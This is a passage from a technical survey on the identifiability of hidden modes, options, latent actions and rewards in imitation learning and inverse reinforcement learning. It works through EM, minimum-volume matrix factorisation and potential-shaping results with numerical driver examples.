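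The theorem doesn't apply to models with two options where every probability is a separate table entry and there are no further restrictions. In these models, the ambiguity between ending and choosing gives a continuous curve of equivalent parameters through the true ones. Some of them are arbitrarily close to the truth, so κ can't be below 1. This holds even if the M-step has a unique answer with unlimited data, as it would under the strong concavity that Zhang and Paschalidis expect in some models with separate table entries.

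### The four-state example

Zhang and Paschalidis tested their algorithm on an expert that moves along a row of four states. The action RIGHT leads to a state drawn uniformly from the present one and those to its right, and LEFT does the same on the other side. One option heads for the left end and the other for the right end. Three numbers describe the whole policy:

- The expert chooses the option for the nearer end with probability 0.6.
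- Each option moves in its own direction with probability 0.7.
- An option ends with probability 0.8 at its own end of the row and 0.2 elsewhere.

The failure probability ζ is 0.1, and the algorithm knows it.

Since several states and both options share these parameters, the transition probabilities determine how often options end. In the second state, both options end with the same probability β. The two switching probabilities there are 0.12 and 0.16, and their sum must equal β + 0.1 × (1 − β), so β is 0.2. This gives a choice probability of 0.6. The restrictions also exclude a relabelled copy of the model, because they don't allow an option that moves mostly right but ends mostly at the left.

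An unrestricted table for the same expert would have 20 free probabilities: eight for the actions, eight for the endings and four for the choices. Even if the transition probabilities were known exactly, one degree of freedom would remain in each of the four states. The experiment therefore tests EM on a model whose restricted form already removes this ambiguity.

Zhang and Paschalidis generated 50 recordings, discarded the first 10,000 steps of each so that the frequencies could settle, and used the next 5,000, 8,000 or 10,000. Every run started from the guess (0.5, 0.6, 0.7), 0.17 away from the true values (0.6, 0.7, 0.8). The average error fell exponentially at first, and longer recordings gave smaller errors, consistent with the theorem. But after about 300 iterations, the average error rose slightly and then levelled off. On some recordings, the estimates had settled at poor stationary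 points of the likelihood. Zhang and Paschalidis suggest stopping early.

With 8,000 steps, the algorithm reduced the error by half or more on only about 60% of recordings, even though the model had just three parameters and was correctly specified. The starting guess also mattered. In another test, each parameter started at a random distance below its true value. When that distance was at most 0.2, the average error fell by at least half, but when it could be as large as 0.3, the algorithm didn't get close to the true values.

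The analyst's assumption about the option active before the recording mattered much less. Varying the assumed probability of that option between 0.2 and 0.8 changed the final average error by only 0.7% with 5,000 steps. The theoretical bound on the starting option's influence is far more pessimistic, since it takes about 8,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its initial size.

### Larger models

Discovery of Deep Options, an algorithm by Fox and colleagues, applies the same idea to neural networks. A full M-step isn't feasible for large networks, so the algorithm takes a small step in the direction that increases the likelihood. It can also build a hierarchy by learning short options first and then longer ones that call them.

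To make this manageable, Fox and colleagues often assume that the choice policy picks every option with equal probability in every state. With two options, this assumption alone resolves the ambiguity. It makes each ending probability twice the corresponding switching probability, so an analyst would infer model C even if model D were true. The data could contradict the assumption only through the first option of each demonstration or a switching probability above one half. With three or more options, the assumption restricts behavior more, because an expert who leaves one option must then move to each of the others equally often.

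In a four-room grid world with four options, Fox and colleagues found that the fixed policy did little harm and sometimes helped. But they judged the options by how much those options sped up later learning, and an option can speed up learning even if the demonstrator didn't use it.

Flexible networks also make it harder to determine how long a skill lasts. Fox and colleagues point out that a single, sufficiently flexible option that never ends can represent any Markov policy, and so can a set of options that each end after one action. The length of the fitted options therefore depends on how flexible the analyst makes each network.

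The starting point can also affect which options are recovered. In a grid world with two rooms, one run produced one option for going from left to right and another for going from right to left. When Fox and colleagues first clustered the data and started from the clusters, they got one option for going from either room to the centre and another for going from the centre into either room. They compare the two sets by how easy they are to plan with, not by their likelihood, so it is unclear whether the data favour one of them.

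A test on human demonstrations gave more encouraging results. Eight surgeons performed needle passing, suturing and knot tying with a surgical robot, and experts marked where one activity gave way to the next. For 72% of the boundaries the algorithm found, there was exactly one expert mark within a window of 300 milliseconds, compared with 14% for random guessing. This measure doesn't include expert marks that the algorithm missed. The algorithm also places a boundary only where the most probable option changes, so it would miss the end of an option if a surgeon finished one stitch and began another with the same option.

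Giammarino and Paschalidis (2021), in *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, speed up the E-step with an algorithm that reads each state and action once and keeps running totals. The usual method goes through the whole recording in every iteration. They also add penalties that favour options that the expert chooses about equally often overall but in different states. With two options, these penalties can pick out one of the choice policies that fit equally well, but they reflect the analyst's preference, not a fact about the expert.

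On three standard control tasks, the online algorithm did about as well as the usual one, and in a grid world it did better. Giammarino and Paschalidis scored each fitted policy by the reward it earned. Like a test of prediction, this score can't distinguish between observationally equivalent models.

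## What do differences between demonstrators add?

The methods for identifying types and switching modes need several choices from the same mode or related ones. An expert who redraws the mode at every step never provides such choices. But if the data include who produced each demonstration, differences between demonstrators can partly make up for the lack of them.

Suppose a video shows a television whose channel changes now and then. An observer can't tell whether someone off camera is using a remote control or the set is faulty. But if the channel changes more often with some viewers than with others, and viewers affect the set only through the remote, the differences must come from their choices. Felix Schur gives this example in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, a paper on when demonstrations can reveal actions that nobody recorded.

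### Hidden actions and known demonstrators

In Schur's setting, the observer sees each state, the next state and the identity e of the demonstrator, but no actions. Let π_e(a|s) be the probability that demonstrator e takes action a in state s. The next state then has the distribution

P(s'|s,e) = Σ P(s'|s,a) π_e(a|s),

where the sum runs over the actions. This relies on an exclusion restriction: once we know the state and the action, the demonstrator's identity tells us nothing more about the next state. The restriction fails if one driver's car has better brakes.

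For a single state, the equation is a product of matrices,

P = TΠ.

Each column of P holds one demonstrator's next-state probabilities, each column of T holds one action's, and each column of Π is one demonstrator's policy. Finding T and Π from P = TΠ is a form of nonnegative matrix factorisation. As with the table from two forks, we can insert an invertible matrix S between the factors, since TΠ = (TS)(S⁻¹Π), and many choices of S leave valid probabilities in both TS and S⁻¹Π.

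Schur therefore also requires P to have rank k, where k is the number of actions. This means that there must be at least k demonstrators and k possible next states, and that no action's effect can be a weighted sum of the others' effects. If two actions have the same effect in some state, the analyst can at best recover them as a single action.

Schur also requires the demonstrators' policies to be "sufficiently scattered". With three actions, we can draw each policy as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for always turning left, always going straight on and always turning right. Roughly, a rubber band around the demonstrators' points must enclose the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. In symbols,

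{x : x₁ + … + x_k ≥ √(k − 1) × ‖x‖} ⊆ cone(Π),

where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, and cone(Π) contains every sum of Π's columns with weights of zero or more. A technical addition excludes borderline cases, in which the band touches the circle somewhere other than on the triangle's sides.

Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, compare sufficient scattering with an older condition called separability, which here would require, for each action, a demonstrator who always takes it. Sufficient scattering is weaker, but Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, point out that every action still needs at least k − 1 demonstrators who never take it. With two actions, the conditions coincide, so one demonstrator must always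 turn left and another must always turn right.

### The minimum-volume criterion

Many factorisations can still fit the data exactly. Schur chooses the one with the smallest det(TᵀT), which is the squared volume spanned by the columns of T. This amounts to assuming that the actions' effects are no more different than the data require. The proof that this recovers the truth is short:

1. Because P has rank k, any other exact factorisation has the form TS and AΠ, where A is the inverse of S. The columns of A sum to 1, since all the columns of probabilities do.
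2. No entry of AΠ is negative, so each row r of A has a nonnegative product with every column of Π, and hence with every point in the set on the left of the condition above. This is possible only if ‖r‖ is at most the sum of r's entries.
3. The determinant of A is at most the product of its rows' lengths, and therefore at most the product of their sums. The k row sums add up to k, so their product is at most 1.
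4. The squared volume of TS is det(TᵀT) divided by the square of A's determinant. It is never below the true value, and it equals the true value only if A merely renumbers the actions.

These steps come from Schur's proof for continuous states, where the effects are distributions rather than columns of numbers. For finite states, Schur cites a theorem by Fu and colleagues in which each action's weights sum to 1 across demonstrators. This problem instead requires each demonstrator's weights to sum to 1, and Barbarino and colleagues state the theorem for that case.

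### The same algebra with hidden modes

Schur doesn't consider hidden modes, so the results that follow are a derivation from the same algebra and not theorems from the paper. Suppose the observer sees the actions, and demonstrator e uses mode k in state s with probability w_e(k|s). Then

π(a|s,e) = Σ π_k(a|s) w_e(k|s),

where the sum runs over the modes. The mode policies take the place of T and the weights take the place of Π. The theorem then applies to a state under these conditions:

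- All demonstrators share the same mode policies. They may search for parking more or less often, but a searching driver must behave the same whoever it is. A cautious driver who slows more in every mode breaks this condition.
- No mode's policy in that state is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least K actions.
- There are at least K demonstrators, and their weights are sufficiently scattered. If there are exactly K, each must use only one mode, and no two may use the same one.

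Demonstrations from a single state with two actions can't distinguish three modes. One mode's action probabilities are always a mixture of the other two's, so two modes are enough to fit any number of demonstrators.

The analyst can overcome this limit by combining several states if each demonstrator's weights are the same in all of them. Each demonstrator's action probabilities from all the states then go into one long column. The earlier drivers who commute, look for parking or look for a house number fail the rank condition on each street alone but meet it when their two streets are combined. From the combined factorisation, the analyst can also tell which policies on the two streets belong together.

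How different the demonstrators must be depends on the number of modes. Suppose there are three modes and three actions, and each mode chooses a different action with probability 0.6 and the other two with probability 0.2 each. Six drivers each use two modes, and every combination of a main mode and a second mode occurs once. If the main mode has a weight of 0.7, the weights are sufficiently scattered and the criterion recovers the true modes, even though no driver uses only one. If the main mode has a weight of 0.6, the weights are not sufficiently scattered, and three wrong modes fit all six drivers exactly with a smaller volume than the true modes. Each wrong mode chooses two actions with probability 0.44 and the third with probability 0.12. An analyst who accepted these modes would conclude that each mode avoids one action, when each actually favours one.

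The threshold in this example is two thirds, and being just above it is not enough in practice. Barbarino and colleagues prove that the criterion tolerates some error in P, but the tolerance shrinks to zero as the demonstrators approach the limit of the condition.

With two modes, the criterion needs one driver who only commutes and another who only searches. In the earlier example, one driver turns left at a fork half the time and the other does so 80% of the time. Any two modes fit if one turns left with probability at most 0.5 and the other with probability at least 0.8. The minimum-volume solution is 0.5 and 0.8, which treats each driver as having a single mode. If the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, this solution is wrong, and checking the fitted weights wouldn't reveal the error because they are perfectly scattered.

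*Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) notes that minimising the volume of one factor is equivalent to maximising the volume of the other. Choosing the minimum-volume solution therefore assumes that the demonstrators differ as much as possible in how they use the modes. This assumption could be justified if the group is large and varied. According to Barbarino and colleagues, the minimum-volume solution is the maximum-likelihood estimate if every mix of weights is equally probable. With two modes and 100 demonstrators drawn this way, the most extreme ones would on average be within about 1% of using a single mode.

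Less extreme differences are enough when the components don't overlap. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) uses videos of two agents to work out which parts of a scene the agents control. Those parts change differently for each agent, while the background changes the same way for both. In the simplest case, an agent ends up in one of two states, and the agents differ in how often they reach each. Because each frame belongs to only one state, the best classifier for guessing which agent a frame came from sorts the frames exactly by state, however small the difference between the agents. Modes, however, usually overlap, since a commuter and a searching driver can both slow down.

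### Histories and repeated choices

Other observed variables can replace the demonstrator's identity if they change the mode weights but not the mode policies. In econometrics, *Inference on two component mixtures under tail restrictions* (2021) studies this structure with two distributions whose shares depend on a recorded variable, and adds restrictions on the distributions' tails. For example, if only searching drivers ever crawl and only commuters ever drive very fast, extreme speeds can isolate each mode, as data from drivers who use a single mode would.

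The driver's own past may serve the same purpose as differences between demonstrators. The probability of the next action given the history h is P(a|h) = Σ b(k|h) π_k(a|s), which has the same form as the equation for demonstrators. Each history that leads to state s therefore acts as a separate demonstrator, as long as the driver has no habits that link one action directly to the next.

If a driver's mode never changes, long histories leave little doubt about which mode it is. In the example where commuters slow with probability 0.1 and searchers with probability 0.7, a driver who hasn't slowed on any of five blocks is searching with probability 0.4%, and one who has slowed on all five is almost certainly searching. But if the driver changes mode between blocks with probability 0.2, the probability of searching on the next block is between 0.2 and 0.8, whatever the history. The minimum-volume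 criterion would then give slowing probabilities of about 0.26 and 0.57 rather than 0.1 and 0.7. The argument from three successive blocks recovers the true values because it also uses the fact that the same modes produced the earlier actions.

Identity is most useful in combination with repeated choices. Suppose two drivers keep one type for each whole morning, and a camera covers two identical blocks. The first driver searches on 50% of mornings and the second on 80%. The first slows on 40% of blocks, and on both blocks on 25% of mornings. The second slows on 58% of blocks, and on both blocks on 39.4% of mornings. As at the fork, the two slowing probabilities are the roots of x² − bx + c, where

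0.25 = 0.4b − c

0.394 = 0.58b − c

The solution is b = 0.8 and c = 0.07, and the roots are 0.1 and 0.7. The analyst needed three blocks with one driver but needs only two with two known drivers, because the driver's identity serves as the third observation in Kruskal's theorem. This works even though each driver uses more than one type and the analyst assumes nothing about volume.

### One labelling for all states

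When the analyst factorises each state separately, the numbering of the modes can differ from state to state. Schur proves that hidden actions keep a single numbering if the states form a connected space, each action's effect changes continuously with the state, and no two actions have the same effect at any state. At each state there is a gap between the two closest effects. At states close enough to it, every effect has changed by less than a quarter of that gap, so each recovered effect is still nearest to the one it matched before. The numbering therefore can't change between nearby states, and since the space is connected, it can't change anywhere.

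To match hidden modes across states, the modes' policies would have to vary continuously over a connected set of states and never coincide. Positions along a street form a connected set, unlike a list of separate blocks. Within a connected region, knowing the right names for the modes in one state is enough to name them in every state. If every driver stops at a red light, the policies coincide there, and a single street splits into two stretches whose modes are numbered independently. In a space with more dimensions, the analyst may be able to follow the modes around such a point.

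Lachapelle obtains a single labelling of hidden actions without knowing who the demonstrator is. The analysis covers latent action policy learning, which trains two neural networks on pairs of a state x and the next state x'. An encoder q̂ assigns a label â to each pair, and a predictor ĝ uses x and â to predict x'. Lachapelle's version minimises the average of

‖x' − ĝ(x,â)‖² + β H(q̂).

The first term is the prediction error. H is the entropy of the label, which is zero when the encoder is certain, and β is a positive weight. Both networks must be continuous.

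Lachapelle wants the labels to have three properties, and each needs more assumptions than the one before it:

| Property | Meaning | Assumptions about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same action in the same state always gets the same label | The next state depends only on the state and action, each action's effect is continuous in the state, and different actions always have different effects |
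| Disentanglement | An action keeps its label from state to state | In addition, the states in which the expert takes a given action form a connected set |
| Informativeness | Different actions get different labels | In addition, for any two actions there is a state where the expert's data include both |

The analyst doesn't need to know the number of actions, as long as there are at least as many labels. The result depends mostly on the assumptions about effects. In a deterministic environment where every action has a different effect, the next state reveals which action was taken, and the analyst only has to name it. Few experts satisfy the equivalent assumption for hidden modes, which is that each mode always takes an action that no other mode takes in that state.

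A deterministic expert can break the last property, because the predictor then doesn't need the label. If the driver always goes straight on in one region and always turns left in another, the encoder can give both actions the same label. If the two regions touch, however, a continuous predictor still needs two labels, because it can't jump from one action's effect to the other's at the boundary. Lachapelle's definitions count such a boundary as shared by both actions. If there is a gap between the regions, one label can serve for both actions.

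### Diverse skills that a learner invents

*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi et al., 2025) studies an agent that practises skills without an external reward, which is a different problem from recovering an expert's skills. The algorithm, Contrastive Successor Features, draws each skill z as a random direction in feature space, so the skill is known from the start. It rewards the agent for moving in that direction and trains an encoder φ so that the skill can be inferred from changes in the features.

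The theorem says that the encoder recovers the true state up to a linear transformation: φ(o) = As, where o is the observation, s is the state and A is a fixed matrix. Its main conditions are:

- There are enough different skills to span the state space.
- Under each skill, changes of state cluster around the skill's direction in a particular bell-shaped distribution. Over all skills, every direction is equally common.
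- An ideal observer could tell from a change of state which skill the agent was using.
- Observations are continuous functions of the state, and different states look different.
- The encoder reaches the best possible value of its training objective, which has a specific linear form.

The bell-shaped distribution gives every direction some probability under every skill, which conflicts with a literal reading of the condition that an observer can identify the skill. Reizinger and colleagues also offer a weaker definition of diversity, which requires only that different skills lead to different distributions of next states. A policy that chooses all actions with equal probability under every skill does not meet even this definition.

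Reizinger and colleagues used R² to measure how well a linear function of the learned features predicted the true state of simulated robots. R² was high for a running cheetah, an ant and a four-legged robot when the encoder received the state directly. When the encoder received images of the four-legged robot instead, R² was still high for the features but more moderate for changes in the features. For the ant, a small fixed set of skills lowered both R² and the range of states the agent visited. None of these tests involved a hidden skill, and the theorem does not show that a demonstrator's policies or modes can be identified.

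### What a few labelled examples add

Once the rest of the model is known, labels can be used to name the hidden actions. In *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2019) first learned a policy over hidden actions from states alone. Their agent then took a limited number of steps in the environment to match the hidden actions to real ones. They let the match depend on the state, because "move up" looks like "move down" when an agent is upside down. If the labelling is consistent across states, as in Lachapelle's theorem, the same match works in every state.

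Labels can also help determine what the hidden variable represents. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested latent action learning on four simulated robot tasks with moving backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colours. An improved method learned latent actions that were eight times better at predicting the true actions, but the resulting policies were only slightly better than those trained directly on the few available action labels. Using true actions for about 2.5% of the data while learning the latent actions, instead of only afterwards, raised performance 4.2-fold on average. The policies then performed almost half as well as an agent trained with every action labelled.

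Lachapelle's theorem helps explain why discrete labels often work well, but it doesn't cover continuous actions. Nikulin and colleagues, whose robots had continuous actions, found that forcing the labels to be discrete produced worse labels, even without distractions.

Seeing every action doesn't entirely remove the problem of irrelevant variables. *CausalWAM* (2026) studies robot models that use the same hidden variables to predict how a scene will change and to generate actions. Such a model can fit the demonstrations even if its actions depend on something that didn't influence the demonstrator, such as the tablecloth. *CausalWAM* constrains how the actions may depend on the hidden variables but lets the scene prediction use all of them.

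An analyst might label hidden modes by asking drivers what they are doing. The analyst can't put a driver into a mode the way they can try an action to see its effect. Even a few answers can settle questions that unlimited unlabelled data leave open. At the original fork, if model B is true and each mode takes its preferred turn only three times in four, there is a 0.3% chance that 20 labelled turns all match model A. This assumes that drivers report their modes correctly and that being asked doesn't change how they drive.

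## Does recovering the modes also reveal the expert's rewards?

Suppose an analyst has recovered every mode policy exactly and wants to know the expert's goal in each mode. A policy reflects both how much the expert likes an action in itself and how much the expert likes the states it leads to. Separating the two is difficult even with a single mode.

If experts always took the best action, their policies would reveal very little. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant reward would explain any such policy, because it makes every action equally good. Most results therefore assume that choices are partly random and follow the softmax rule:

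Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and following the same rule afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. Economists derive the rule from random influences that only the decision maker sees, while machine learning researchers derive it from a bonus for varied behaviour. Kang proves that both derivations lead to the same policy, so we can't tell them apart from recordings.

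### What one policy implies about the reward

Taking logarithms of the last equation gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting for Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

The analyst knows the policy and the environment but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of the function V gives exactly one reward for which the observed policy is optimal. A reward has |S| × |A| numbers, but a policy has only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, which leaves one free number for each state.

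This freedom is potential shaping. Replacing V with V − h changes the reward to r(s,a) + γE[h(s')] − h(s). Q(s,a) then falls by h(s) for every action in a state, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that, in a fixed environment with a known discount factor, no other change to the reward preserves the policy.

For example, suppose a driver chooses on every block whether to be on the main road or a side street next. The driver chooses the side street with probability 0.5 from the main road and 0.8 from the side street, and γ is 0.9. All three of these rewards explain the driver's behaviour exactly:

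| Reward | Main road to main road | Main road to side street | Side street to main road | Side street to side street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: V is zero everywhere | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| B: choosing the main road is worth 0 | 0 | −0.82 | 0 | 0.56 |
| C: choosing the side street is worth 0 | −0.42 | 0 | −1.81 | 0 |

Rewards A, B and C differ in whether a driver on the main road likes turning off it. Under A, the driver is indifferent to the turn. Under B, the driver dislikes the turn but makes it half the time because the side street is a better place to be. Under C, the driver likes the turn.

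Reward A is log π(a|s), which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. An expert with this reward has no reason to plan ahead, since every state has the same value. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted expert.

The differences matter when the environment changes. Suppose the city turns the side street into a loop, so that both choices lead back to the main road. Only the immediate rewards then affect the choice, and a driver on the main road would choose the side street with probability 50% under A, 30.5% under B and 60.4% under C.

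This is consistent with the result of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) that potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment, because their rewards can depend on the state that the expert actually reaches. Writing the reward as r(s,a) averages the shaping term over the next states in the present environment, and this average no longer cancels out in a different one.

### Fixing the reward of one action

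One solution is to assume that the analyst knows the reward of one action in each state. Call this action a₀ and let its reward be 0. The calculation has three steps:

1. The differences in log-probability give the differences in value, since log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀). This step is due to Hotz and Miller (1993).
2. For the known action, the reward formula becomes V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a₀) V(s'). This is one linear equation for each state, and the system has exactly one solution because γ is below 1.
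3. Putting V back into the formula gives the rewards of all the other actions.

Rewards B and C come from this calculation with different choices of a₀. For B, the equation on the main road is V = 0.693 + 0.9V, so V = 6.93.

Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The assumption doesn't limit which policies the model can fit, but it affects what the analyst concludes about the driver's tastes, so it needs support from outside the demonstrations. In the bus engine model, for example, the analyst takes the cost of a new engine as known. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of serialised fiction in which readers can stop at any time and then receive nothing more from the story.

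### Observing the same reward in more than one environment

A second environment can replace the known action. Suppose the analyst sees the driver both before and after the city builds the loop, and after the change the driver turns off the main road 30.5% of the time. The log-odds of turning off are then −0.82, which must equal the immediate reward of turning off minus that of staying. Before the change, the log-odds were 0, so the better future on the side street must have been worth 0.82. Dividing by γ gives a difference of 0.92 between the values of the two streets. The rewards are now determined up to a constant added to all of them, which never affects behaviour.

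In general, both environments must imply the same reward for every state and action:

log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')].

There are |S| × |A| equations and 2|S| unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if the equation without its log π terms holds only when V₁ or V₂ is constant. In that case, at most one reward, up to an added constant, explains both policies.

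Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a rank test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The coefficients of the unknown values form a matrix, and the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when that matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The driver's matrix is 4 × 4 and has rank 3, so it passes. With three experts in different environments, the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

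The environments can also differ only in the discount factor, as when the analyst compares a patient driver with an impatient one who has the same tastes. According to Rolland and colleagues, this works if and only if the actions differ enough in where they lead that the differences between their transition matrices, stacked on top of each other, have rank |S| − 1. The original streets meet this condition, but the loop doesn't because both choices there have the same effect.

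Some rewards remain undetermined however many experts the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that changes regardless of the expert's actions and the rest of the state. If the expert gets an extra reward on sunny days, its choices cannot affect that reward, so its behaviour does not reveal it. This ambiguity has little effect on the accuracy of predictions as long as the expert cannot influence the weather.

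In practice the analyst has to estimate the policies and transitions, and both papers warn about the resulting errors. A tiny error in a matrix's entries can change its rank. If the two environments are almost alike, small errors in the policies can also produce large errors in the inferred reward.

### Deadlines and simple rewards

A deadline can help even in a single environment. On the last block of a drive, there are no later rewards to consider, so the log-odds show the difference between the immediate rewards. On the block before that, the log-odds also reflect the value of being on each street for the last block, which lets the analyst compare rewards across streets. Two decisions are enough if the driver starts on the main road.

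Kim and co-authors proved a result of this kind in 2021 for environments where each action has only one possible outcome, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random outcomes. The reward must not change over time, the analyst must know any reward paid at the end, and the expert must be able to reach every state by the end and to reach states at suitably varied times. One sufficient condition is that the starting state can lead directly back to itself and the horizon is at least one step longer than the number of moves needed to reach every state. The result fails in a town where every move alternates between two groups of blocks, because the driver can't affect which group they are in at any given time.

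Analysts can also restrict the reward, for example by assuming that it depends only on the state. Demonstrations can contradict this assumption. A driver who cared only about which street they were on would choose the side street with the same probability from either street, since each choice leads to the same place from both. The driver who chooses it with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 doesn't fit the assumption. Adversarial IRL, a neural network method, relies on this assumption to separate immediate rewards from future value. Kang shows that the method also needs actions whose outcomes are certain, a sufficiently connected environment and training that reaches an exact equilibrium.

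If the reward can change over time, one number can be chosen freely for each state at each time step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, narrow down the possible rewards by preferring simple ones. Their first method minimizes the number of times the reward changes. It works backwards from the deadline and extends each interval for as long as a single reward can explain every policy in it. They prove that this gives the minimum in polynomial time. Their second method minimizes the number of features used to build the reward, a harder problem that they solve approximately.

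These methods need the policy at each time step, so they suit experts who all change their rewards on the same schedule. They don't directly apply to drivers who start searching at different, unrecorded times. An expert whose goals change often could also appear to have more stable goals.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select one of the rewards that fit the expert's behavior, and proves how quickly an estimate approaches that reward as the amount of data grows. The selected reward may not be the expert's own.

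### An expert who doesn't expect to switch

With K modes, there are K unknown value functions V₁, …, V_K, which give K × |S| free numbers. Their effect on the rewards depends on whether the expert expects its mode to change.

An expert who doesn't expect this plans as if the present mode would last forever. Each mode then has its own equation:

r_k(s,a) = log π_k(a|s) + V_k(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V_k(s').

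The analyst can treat each mode as a separate expert, and each reward is determined up to its own potential shaping. This treatment is exact when the modes are types. In *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (2019), for instance, each person has K potential value functions, one for each type they might be.

Some methods use a separate value equation for each mode, even when the expert can switch between modes. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, divide demonstrations into segments with different intentions and solve for each reward separately, as do Sheng and colleagues. In both models the intention can change at any step, but the value equations don't account for these possible changes.

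Zhu and colleagues' method also has to choose among the rewards that fit. For each state, it solves a system of linear equations for the rewards of the actions there. The coefficients in every row sum to zero, so adding the same number to all the rewards in a state gives another solution. A standard least-squares routine picks the solution whose rewards average zero in each state. This acts as a normalisation, much like setting one action's reward to zero, and is not evidence about which states the expert prefers.

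### An expert who expects to switch

Now suppose the expert knows its current mode and the mode transition probabilities. We can treat each combination of a state and a mode as a single, larger state. Taking action a in state s and mode k leads to state s' and mode j with probability P(s'|s,a) T(j|k,s'). Applying the earlier formula to these combinations gives

r_k(s,a) = log π_k(a|s) + V_k(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) Σ_j T(j|k,s') V_j(s').

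The value of each mode now depends on the values of the modes it can turn into. This approach is natural in economics, where models usually assume the decision maker knows the hidden variable. *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) allows this variable either to stay fixed or to follow a Markov chain.

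A driver on the same two streets sometimes commutes and sometimes searches for parking. On either street, the driver chooses the side street with probability 0.1 when commuting and 0.4 when searching. The mode never changes when the driver reaches the main road, but it changes with probability 0.2 in either direction when they reach the side street. As before, γ is 0.9 and choosing the main road is worth 0 in both modes.

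For the main road, V_k = −log π_k(main road) + 0.9V_k, so commuting has a value of 1.05 and searching has a value of 5.11. These values are the same on both streets and under both assumptions because choosing the main road never changes the mode.

If the driver doesn't expect to switch, the future looks equally good whichever street they choose, so the reward for choosing the side street is the log-odds of choosing it. If the driver does expect to switch, choosing the side street while searching carries a 20% chance of losing a mode worth 4.05 more than the other. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.05 = 0.73, and the immediate reward must be higher by this amount to explain the same behaviour. A commuting driver has the same chance of gaining the more valuable mode, so the immediate reward must be lower by 0.73.

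| | Commuting | Searching |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the side street | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward for the side street, no switch expected | −2.20 | −0.41 |
| Reward for the side street, switch expected | −2.93 | 0.32 |

The same recordings therefore imply that a searching driver dislikes side streets under one assumption and likes them under the other. An experiment could test which assumption is right. If the side street stopped causing mode changes and drivers knew this, a searching driver who had expected to switch would choose it 58% of the time, while one who had never expected to switch would still choose it 40% of the time.

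A similar mistake could arise in Zhu and colleagues' simulated grid world, where hitting a barrier gives the expert a 30% chance of changing its policy. A real expert might avoid barriers so that it could keep pursuing its goal. An analyst who used separate equations would attribute the avoidance to a dislike of barriers.

### What the coupled equations add

When the expert expects to switch modes, the rewards of different modes become comparable. Adding a constant to the reward of every action in one mode has no effect if the modes have separate equations, but in the coupled equations it can make that mode more or less attractive to enter. Suppose choosing the main road is worth 0.41 to a commuting driver instead of 0. The two modes then have the same value, and the searching driver's reward for the side street returns to −0.41. An analyst who fixes the reward of one action therefore has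 to set its value correctly in each mode relative to the others.

The exception is a mode that switches with probabilities that don't depend on the state, which makes it an exogenous variable like the weather. Adding a constant to one mode's reward then has no effect on behaviour, even if the expert expects to switch, and by the result of Rolland and colleagues, the constant can't be identified from any number of environments. Expecting to switch can still affect behaviour through other parts of the reward. For example, a searching driver may stay near the main road because they will soon be commuting again.

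The coupled equations also leave more uncertainty about any single mode's reward. Suppose there are two modes, and each can turn into the other in every state. The first mode's reward can then change by u(s) − γE[w(s')] for any two functions u and w, as long as the second mode's reward changes to match. Potential shaping allows only changes with u = w. An analyst interested in only one mode therefore has twice as many free numbers as under potential shaping.

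The analyst also needs to know T. Where the demonstrations leave T uncertain, as at the red light, each possible T can imply different rewards. But the ambiguity between ending an option and choosing the next one does not matter here, because the equation contains only the overall transition probabilities.

That changes if the expert chooses its options instead of having mode changes happen to it. Suppose the driver also picks options by a softmax rule. Then log μ(j|s) − log μ(k|s) = V_j(s) − V_k(s), so the choice probabilities determine how much more one option is worth than another. But the earlier models C and D produce identical demonstrations, even though commuting and searching are equally valuable in C and commuting is worth 1.39 more in D.

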